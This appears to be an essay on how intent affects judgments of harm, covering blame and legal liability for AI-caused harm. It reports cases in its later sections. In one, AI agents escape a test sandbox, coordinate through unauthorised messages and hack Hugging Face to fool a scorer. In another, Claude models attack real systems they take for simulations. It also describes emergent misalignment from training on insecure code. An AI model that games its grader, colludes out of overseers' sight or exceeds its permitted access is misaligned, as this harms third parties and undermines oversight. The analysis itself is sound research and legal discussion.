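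Gilbert reports no experiment in his newspaper essay. His examples differ in much more than intent, because influenza is also familiar and comes back every winter. People can be alarmed by a threat that nobody planned. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders because of a new coronavirus, though that threat was also close and sudden, so it doesn't refute his argument as a whole.

More direct tests keep the situation the same and change what somebody had in mind. In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), the psychologists Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka and the philosopher Kyle Stanford asked people how much danger a child was in while a parent was away, and varied the reason for the absence. People's estimates of the danger were lowest when the absence was unintentional, and rose with disapproval of the parent's reason. The researchers write that people think leaving children alone is "immoral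 and therefore dangerous" (quoted in WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk*, 2016).

Thomas and her colleagues expected people to give lower estimates of danger if they could also say the mother had done wrong, because they would have another way to express disapproval. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that these participants instead inflated the danger even more.

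Participants thought children were safest when the parent's absence was accidental. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* points out that children whose parents leave deliberately are almost certainly safer, since those parents can go over safety rules, leave a phone and say when they will be back, while a parent who is unexpectedly held up has prepared nothing. Participants may have reasonably guessed that a parent who leaves for a bad reason is careless in other ways. That might explain some differences between reasons, but not their judgement of accidental absences.

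The master's thesis *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (Relihan-Johnson, 2018) tested a wider range of risks. In it, 410 Americans were given three stories in which someone takes a risk either deliberately or by accident. On a seven-point scale, they rated a bad outcome as more likely when the act was deliberate (3.77 on average) than when it was accidental (3.29). The difference was clear in two of the stories but not in the third, about a man who might miss a flight. Participants also said how much of an imaginary $100 they would bet on the bad outcome, and intent made no difference to their bets. This is a reason for caution, although people may not think hard about imaginary money.

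A follow-up with 595 people compared good, bad and unclear intentions. In one story, a coin flies off a fairground ride. Participants put the chance that it would hit someone at about 28% if the rider threw it to hit somebody, and at about 17% both if he had tried to stop it and if he hadn't known it was in his pocket. But a man who throws a coin at a crowd is probably more likely to hit someone, so the higher estimate isn't purely bias.

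A better test of the thesis is a story about a woman who bakes a custard pie with expired milk and brings it to a company dinner. The milk is equally likely to make people ill whether or not she hates her colleagues. In the experiment with 410 people, participants still thought illness was more likely if she knew about the milk and kept quiet. In the follow-up, participants put the risk of illness at 28% if she knew and 25% if she didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The story therefore provides only weak evidence that intent affects the perceived risk in the case where it could least affect the real risk.

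In the follow-up, none of the six acts seemed significantly safer when the intentions behind it were good than when they were unclear. If this holds more widely, it supports only half of Gilbert's argument. People are more alarmed when there is a villain, but they may not discount a danger just because there isn't one.

### Whether sensitivity to intent is a mistake

Raising an estimate of past damage because the damage was intended is an error. The seven costs on the screen added up to $2,862 regardless of who caused them. A victim who learns that a neighbour ruined him on purpose may suffer more, and a court may reasonably put a price on that suffering, but it should do so openly as a separate loss.

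It is often sensible to expect more harm from someone who meant to cause it. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mental states* that people rely heavily on motives and desires when they judge character, which fits with using those judgements to predict what a person will do in other situations. For example, people think worse of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, although they don't consider either request wrong. The table would cost nobody more than the bonus, but asking for it seems to reveal something about how he will behave. Althaus and his co-authors rely on similar reasoning when they count only intended deaths.

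Suppose a water shortage costs the town $2,862 each time it happens. If drought comes one year in ten, its expected cost next year is about $286. If there is an 80% chance that the landowner will divert the river again, the expected cost of the diversion is about $2,290. The mayor should therefore be willing to spend roughly eight times as much to prevent the diversion as to prevent the drought, even though both did the same damage last summer.

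She should probably also spend it differently. A deeper well may be a good defence against drought, but the landowner might sabotage it, so a court order or a guard could be worth more against him. Punishment can also deter him, but it can't prevent a drought. The wish to blame therefore has a practical use, and Ames and Fiske (2015) connect it with predicting and controlling how other people behave.

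But the mayor would overestimate the expected loss if she started from the inflated figure of $5,120. Multiplying it by the 80% chance of another diversion gives $4,096, nearly twice the correct amount, because it counts the landowner's intent once in the size of the loss and again in the chance of another diversion. Ames and Fiske suspect that governments make a similar mistake, spending too much on preventing murder and terrorism and too little on problems such as malnutrition and global warming. Their experiments did not involve real budgets, and some extra spending on terrorism is reasonable because terrorists adapt to defences. But their suspicion is plausible where officials treat past damage as larger because somebody intended it.

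Intent is also only one reason to expect a harm to recur. If the almond farmer has a 95% chance of diverting the river again, his expected cost is about $2,719, more than the landowner's. The irrigation program could be even more predictable, whether or not anyone thinks it has intentions.

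## How people and the law judge harm done by machines

César Hidalgo, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, and his colleagues ran more than 80 experiments on how Americans judge people and machines. They described the same kinds of events, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, as the work of either a person or a machine. Hidalgo summarized the results in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

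Other experiments have found exceptions to this rule. The newest ones also test how people divide blame among a machine, its user and the company behind it, which matters more in court.

### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo's rule comes from a statistical model. Participants rate how harmful an act was (H), how intentional it was (I) and how wrong it was (W). The model predicts W from H, from I and from the two multiplied together, since a harm may seem especially wrong when somebody also intended it. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the model to the answers of 625 British participants. With all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, they got these equations:

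- For humans, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- For machines, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

If an act does the greatest possible harm by pure accident (H = 1, I = 0), its predicted wrongness is 0.37 when a human does it and 0.53 when a machine does. For a fully intended act that harms nobody, the predicted wrongness is 0.53 for a human and about 0.42 for a machine.

The rule is therefore right about the direction of the difference but exaggerates its size. Hidalgo's article describes intent as irrelevant to how people judge machines, but in these equations intent counts more than half as much for machines as it does for humans. The model also explains only 27% of the variation in judgements of machines, compared with 51% for humans, so people must be responding to other things as well.

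Zhang and colleagues tested whether people judge a machine more like a human when it is more human-like. In their stories, Alice was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines varied in agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Participants judged Alice's part in nine events, such as a mistake in directing traffic that makes two vehicles collide.

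Agency made a clear difference. For the most harmful kind of accident, the simplified equations predict a wrongness of 0.58 for a machine with little agency, 0.41 for one with a lot, and 0.37 for a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect. People apparently don't need to believe a machine has emotions to judge it by its intentions.

### A robot that knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021) provide stronger evidence against the rule in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season followed and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

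Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in wrongness judgments that the other factors left unexplained, and the illness for only about 2%. This was true whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. But the illness should have mattered most for the robot if people judged machines purely by outcomes.

Participants also seemed to mean literally that the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer offered them weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" in quotation marks, and people did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. This result is less surprising given that the story itself said Jarvis knew. On average, participants did not agree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, whichever kind of agent he was. They condemned the robot for knowingly taking a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to malice.

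In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants blamed a robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human they can hold responsible. This is plausible, but they did not predict the effect, and their experiment did not test the explanation.

The robot that makes its own decisions resembles the version of Alice with a lot of agency, so the two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants, is harder to reconcile with the rule. When an AI system's decision seemed more harmful or unfair, people blamed its designers and users more but hardly changed how much they blamed the system. Their blame for the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame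 a machine at all. A bad outcome can apparently lead people to condemn what a machine did but blame someone else for it.

### Outrage at algorithms

Discrimination is a useful test because people's anger about it depends heavily on the motive they see behind it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter gave their applications low ratings. Participants' outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. They also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In a further study, people were less likely to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated than if a person had.

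People could still trace a motive back to the programmers. When Bigman and colleagues told people that a company hostile to women had written the algorithm, they were as outraged as they were at a human. When the programmers came from a company that treated women equally, people were much less outraged than they were at an algorithm whose background was not described. Another of the experiments fits the theory less well, because describing the algorithm as more human-like made it seem more prejudiced but did not make people more outraged.

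In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) then reported the opposite result from four studies with 1,252 people. For the same discriminatory act, participants thought the algorithm was more motivated by sexism than the human was. People probably look readily for prejudice in a machine, and the details of the story probably affect how much of it they see. Rivalry between laboratories is an unlikely explanation for the conflicting results, since Bigman worked on both projects.

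One machine's behaviour can also change what people expect from other machines. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) described an assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was a named AI, but not of humans in general when it was a named human. Generalising from one AI to others is partly justified as a way of predicting danger, because copies of one model behave alike and a fault in one suggests the same fault in the rest. It is much weaker evidence about a different company's model.

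### Who caused the bank hacking

These earlier studies mostly compare a machine with a person in the same role, but real cases often involve both. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts.

In one scenario, a user asks an AI to generate money, and the AI does so by hacking accounts. Fifty participants rated how much each had caused the resulting losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 80.4 and the user 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome.

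The second experiment varied which choices were made by the user and which by the AI. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the ranking reversed, with the user rated 82 for causation and the AI 62. The difference in blame was larger, with the user at 87 and the AI at 47. People usually see the last agent in a chain as the main cause, but here they saw the person giving the orders as the main cause.

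In another version, the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence over society, and hacked the accounts to get it. Participants rated this AI at 78 for causation and 73 for blame, about the same as the AI that was only trying to fulfil a request for money (80 and 74). The AI's choice of a criminal method was enough to draw high ratings, and an ambition for power did not raise them.

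The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. This shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same contribution. The table gives the average ratings for causation.

| What the agent did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack when asked only for money | 93 | 80 |
| Ordered the hacking | 82 | 56 |
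| Hacked because the other agent ordered it | 84 | 62 |

The human's rating is higher than the AI's for the same choice in every row. The AI's high score in the first experiment therefore doesn't reflect a special harshness towards machines. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference. A human can refuse a criminal order, while people may assume that an AI more or less has to obey.

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants thought the developer was a major cause to about the same degree in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

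Describing the AI differently could have a similar effect. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided it into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money did the same thing as before, but his causation rating fell from 51 to 25. A lawyer defending such a user would therefore have good reason to describe the software as separate parts.

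All five experiments used one kind of crime and participants from Britain and the United States, so the exact numbers may not apply to a car crash or a wrong diagnosis. The overall pattern still makes sense. Participants looked for whoever had chosen the harmful act and were willing to say it was a machine.

### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't make it pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on it. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories in which no one meant to do harm. In one story, an AI system deletes a business's files from a shared server after the server's manager ignored two emails recommending backups.

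The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers it). Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One juror gave it 65% in the deleted files case because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Jurors who thought AI systems could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

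Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had first given identical answers about a leaked manuscript now gave different ones.

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
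| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of fault to the deployer. The third moved the AI's whole share, and part of the deployer's, to the victim and the user. The second juror is the difficult case, since the victim's and the user's shares both rose, but only because all three remaining shares grew in the same proportion to add up to 100%.

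This is why the reported shift ranges from 27% to 73%. If the deployer ought to absorb everything the AI did, then the second juror has moved blame to the wrong people. By that standard, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If jurors should simply remove the AI and keep everyone else's shares in proportion, then the second juror has done nothing unusual. That standard leaves 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. (It excludes two in which the AI had all the fault, since there were no other shares to scale up.)

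The higher figure suits the view that a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee. The lower one fits how American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who can't pay. Most judgements had given the AI no fault to begin with, so the shift affected about 18% or 7% of all judgements that passed the check, depending on the figure used.

Victims in those cases could lose money, because many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault. On a loss of $100,000, the third juror's second answer would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000. In the few places where any fault bars compensation, a juror who shifted even 1% of the fault to a previously faultless victim would leave him with nothing.

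Real jurors discuss a case together, and nobody asks them to assign a share of the blame to the AI first. The experiment therefore can't establish how often blame shifts in real trials, but it shows where some of it might go.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (mens rea) as well as a harmful act. A user who orders an AI to hack a bank easily meets this requirement, because he acts purposely and uses the AI as a tool. If he asked only for money and the AI hacked the bank to get it, he may be reckless if he knew that the system tended to break the law, but he may have no guilty mind if he had no reason to suspect it. A prosecutor might then have nobody to charge, even though the participants who rated the AI at 80 saw it as the main cause.

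Civil law has more options, because its usual purpose is to decide who pays for the harm. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of injury. It doesn't matter what the defendant wanted. The town in the irrigation example could sue the water district for using the program carelessly, even if no one at the district meant to harm the town.

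Strict liability goes further and makes a defendant pay even if he was careful. The European Union will apply it to defective AI products released from 9 December 2026, under a directive that treats software as a product. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American state has enacted such a rule for AI products. The older argument for strict liability comes from cases such as *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while an injured person may be ruined.

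The choice between negligence and strict liability affects what people build as well as who pays for accidents. Suppose a district's irrigation program has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, even with every reasonable safeguard. The program saves the district $6,000 a year compared with a human operator who would never cause such a loss. Under negligence, the careful district pays nothing for the accident, so it saves money by installing the program. Under strict liability, it faces an expected cost of $10,000 a year, which is more than the program saves, so it does better to keep the operator. But strict liability can also discourage useful systems, particularly if their benefits go to people who don't pay for them.

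The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many areas of law besides criminal law depend on intention, including copyright and freedom of speech. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a bribery charge, it is hard to say that it knew the charge was false. Companies could then escape liability by having software do what they would be liable for doing themselves.

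Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, such as reasonable care, that do not depend on what was in anyone's mind. The law would hold the people who design, deploy and use a program, rather than the program itself, responsible for the risks they create. A major practical advantage is that judges would not need a theory of machine minds.

Ayres and Balkin say only that present AI systems lack intentions "in the way that humans do". In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Their approach could help where a law requires intent and a standard of reasonable care would not fit. Lawyers would then have to argue about both what the machine was doing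 and what its owner did.

Legal personhood for AI would not solve the problem by itself. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that the law has long recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But these have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent can act with no legal status and sometimes with no identifiable person responsible for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, since they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

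### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn could create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for what the machines do. As Stuart and Kneer explain the argument, a system that makes its own decisions may do something its owner, user and programmer didn't intend or foresee and could no longer control, so blaming them would be unfair. But blaming the machine seems absurd to most philosophers, because it can't feel guilt or understand what it did wrong.

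Alex Leveringhaus replies that a person who uses such a machine is knowingly taking a risk and is responsible for the result. This is convincing when somebody knew the risk and chose to take it. Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that any such responsibility gap exists.

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants held developers responsible even when they thought the AI was a major cause of the harm. Carro and Lagnado treat this as evidence against the worry about responsibility gaps. But the developer in their experiments had either ignored its own test results or failed to run the tests, so it was clearly at fault. A fairer test would include a developer that had taken every precaution a careful company could take.

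Machines can cause harm for which no one is to blame, but such cases are not unique to machines. An engineer who causes harm by relying on a faulty drawing may be blameless too. Strict liability can compensate the victims in both cases, but it can't give them someone to blame.

Money may not be enough for some victims. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment people want and what a court can deliver. In earlier surveys they describe, people wanted to punish AI systems for harm but were mostly unwilling to give them the assets or independence that punishment would seem to require. Participants also doubted that punishing AI systems would work as retribution or deterrence. Deleting a program may not look like punishment to anybody, and people who blame the machine may not be content to see its developer fined. There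 has been very little research on this, so it is hard to say how many people would be dissatisfied.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sue an AI company without settling any of these questions about machine minds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that its testing practices violate the state's Unfair Competition Law and are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights.

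California's suit against OpenAI does not depend on what the agents were trying to achieve. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices.

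The allegations are meant to show that OpenAI had plenty of warning. According to the suit, OpenAI had spoken about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and, before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents were getting out of the test environment. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that OpenAI officials allegedly told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

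The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so a company in this position might say that nobody could have predicted how they would get in. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should reject this kind of defence, because it would excuse developers whenever the path to an injury was new or complicated. That seems right. Someone who leaves a tiger's cage open can be liable for an attack without having foreseen which street the tiger would take. Developers would have a much better defence if the type of harm were new, but a break-in is hardly a new type of harm from a system undergoing tests of its hacking ability.

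State of mind is still part of the case. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. These accusations concern what the company knew, and California doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI, or any of its agents, wished Hugging Face harm.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If no laboratory has solved the problem, it is harder to say that OpenAI was less careful than its competitors. But OpenAI can't easily claim that the problem surprised it if every laboratory had identified it.

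*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). For 80 incidents, that would be $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so an order to change how it tests its models could matter far more.

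## Whether AI systems that cause harm act from intention or emotion

California can sue OpenAI without establishing what its agents were trying to achieve, but knowing this would help anyone who has to predict what such agents will do next. The incidents of 2026 left unusually good evidence because the models wrote out much of their reasoning as they worked. Unlike with a human defendant, researchers could also rerun some of the incidents from partway through with the facts changed.

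### A test for intention in a machine

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature, as when they expect a dropped alarm clock to fall. From the design stance, they assume the clock works as its makers planned and expect it to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, they ask what a sensible agent with certain beliefs and goals would do. Dennett thought it appropriate to ascribe goals to something whenever this predicts its behaviour well. Most people who play against a chess computer don't know how its program works, but they can predict that it will take an undefended queen because they treat it as wanting to win.

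An observer can predict what a system will do and still be unsure of its goal. Someone who watches the irrigation program drain the town's river every summer could treat it as wanting a large harvest or as wanting the town to go thirsty, and would predict the same gate positions either way. To choose between these descriptions, the observer needs a situation in which the two goals would lead to different actions.

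*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

The irrigation program has 100 units of water, gives no weight to the 20 units the town needs, and can give up 3 points to lock out an operator who might restore the town's supply. The table shows how the test applies to three results of the program's behaviour.

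| Result | Guarantee to imagine | Score for what the program did | Score for the alternative | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full harvest | The crops do just as well if the town gets its 20 units | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| The town's thirst | The town goes thirsty even if the program sends it 20 units | 100 | 80 | No |
| The operator leaving the gates alone | He leaves them alone even if the program does not lock him out | 97 | 100 | Yes |

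These answers match the ordinary distinction between a means and a side effect. By the same reasoning, Ward and colleagues conclude that a robot intends to stay on if it resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee.

Agents often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but keep the money if giving achieved only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore let a group of outcomes count as intended together, as long as no smaller group would have been enough to motivate the action. This excludes outcomes that played no part in Alice's decision, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

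By design, the definition excludes side effects, even those that are certain to occur, which some lawyers would call indirectly intended. A machine found not to have intended a harm in this sense may therefore cause it again.

The test is also harder to interpret when an agent adapts poorly. Ward and colleagues give one version based on the agent's beliefs and another based only on its behaviour, and prove that the two agree if the agent responds optimally to changes in its situation. Real systems often don't respond optimally, so if the irrigation program kept draining the river after its harvest was secure, it might be trying to deprive the town of water, or it might just be following last year's timetable.

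### What OpenAI's agents were after

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete by permitted means. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages without OpenAI's authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

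The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
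| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. The list of motives has no category for hostility towards Hugging Face. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful.

The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had reached improperly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but their attempt to fool this check led them to attack a real company. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

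Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as manipulation. In a few cases agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

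The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain as the pursuit of a high score. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might give the others useful information. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain this, though the investigators did not look into it. The agents also wrote of a "collective" and developed rules about what its members could do. This has some elements of an ideology, since it defined who counted and what was allowed, but it does not seem to have included an enemy.

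These findings about motive are less certain than the finding that the attack happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators had little time to check its classifications. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' motives look more innocent than they were.

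### What drove Anthropic's models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the tests or tried to hide what they did. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to a bias in how they interpreted evidence that their surroundings were real.

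The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in its reasoning at only 1% of its steps.

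In July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their words alone.

The reruns provide better evidence because Anthropic's researchers changed one thing at a time. They took the record of an incident up to a point shortly before a harmful step, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there.

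| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established company | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition in its instructions | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
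| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that its surroundings were real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference. It had assumed that it had permission, and it mostly stopped when it learned that it didn't. Mythos 5 ignored strong hints that it could do real harm but gave up its plan when the message was unmistakable, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Neither response looks like malice, because an agent that wanted to hurt real companies would have no reason to stop on learning that a company was real.

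Two other models tried to quit, or would have if they could. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it. An internal research model attacked neighbouring systems on the network after its original target had shut down, when it had no way to quit without a penalty. When researchers gave it that option in the same situation, it accepted within four steps every time.

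"Recklessness", in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, is roughly the right word if the models consciously disregarded a risk. When researchers paused Mythos 5 soon after it committed to its plan and asked whether the plan might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, that share had fallen almost to zero. The evidence for conscious disregard is therefore fairly good at the start and poor later on, although asking a question can introduce an idea the model hadn't considered. Opus 4.7 almost never considered whether it had permission, which is closer to negligence.

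The models also seemed to become harder to stop as they continued. A reminder of which systems they were allowed to touch stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since reading it. A person might behave similarly whether they had resolved to do harm or were absorbed in a puzzle.

Anthropic was judging its own products and has an interest in finding them careless rather than hostile. It published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

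### Models that voice hostility

Some models produce text that sounds malicious. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

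The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause hostility. It seems to have mattered what kind of assistant would write that code in response to each request.

According to the leading explanation, a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a villainous one more prominent. As a rough illustration, suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than villainous, and that an honest assistant hides a flaw in 1 program out of 100, while a villain does so in 90. After one flawed program the odds are almost even, and after two they are about 82 to 1 in favour of the villain. But if a teacher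 asks for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds remain 99 to 1. Real training adjusts a model's internal settings rather than calculating odds, but it may have a similar effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, directly supports this explanation. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. Other researchers produced similar hostility by training models on bad medical advice or reckless financial advice.

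This probably does not amount to malice. A model that is hostile in one answer out of five and helpful in the rest does not resemble a person with a settled hatred. Most of these experiments also tested what a model would say in a short conversation, not whether it would keep pursuing harm through a long task and look for another route when blocked, as a malicious agent would.

Unlike an actor on stage, an AI model playing a villain can do real harm if it controls real equipment. A model in charge of a town's irrigation gates, for example, could cut off the water while playing its part. If it played the character consistently enough, town officials would have to deal with it much as they would with an enemy, even if it was only acting.

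Training a model to misbehave in one way can also lead it to misbehave in others, even if it never expresses hatred. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which attacking was the only way to complete the task. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for high scores did so in 38% of runs. That version may have learned to play a rule-breaker or to care about its score above everything else, and the result fits both explanations.

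### Emotion inside a language model

Zador and LeCun argued that machines lack drives because they did not evolve, but a model that learns from human writing can pick up patterns that evolution helped to produce in people. Representing emotions helps a model predict what an angry customer or a frightened character will say next. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

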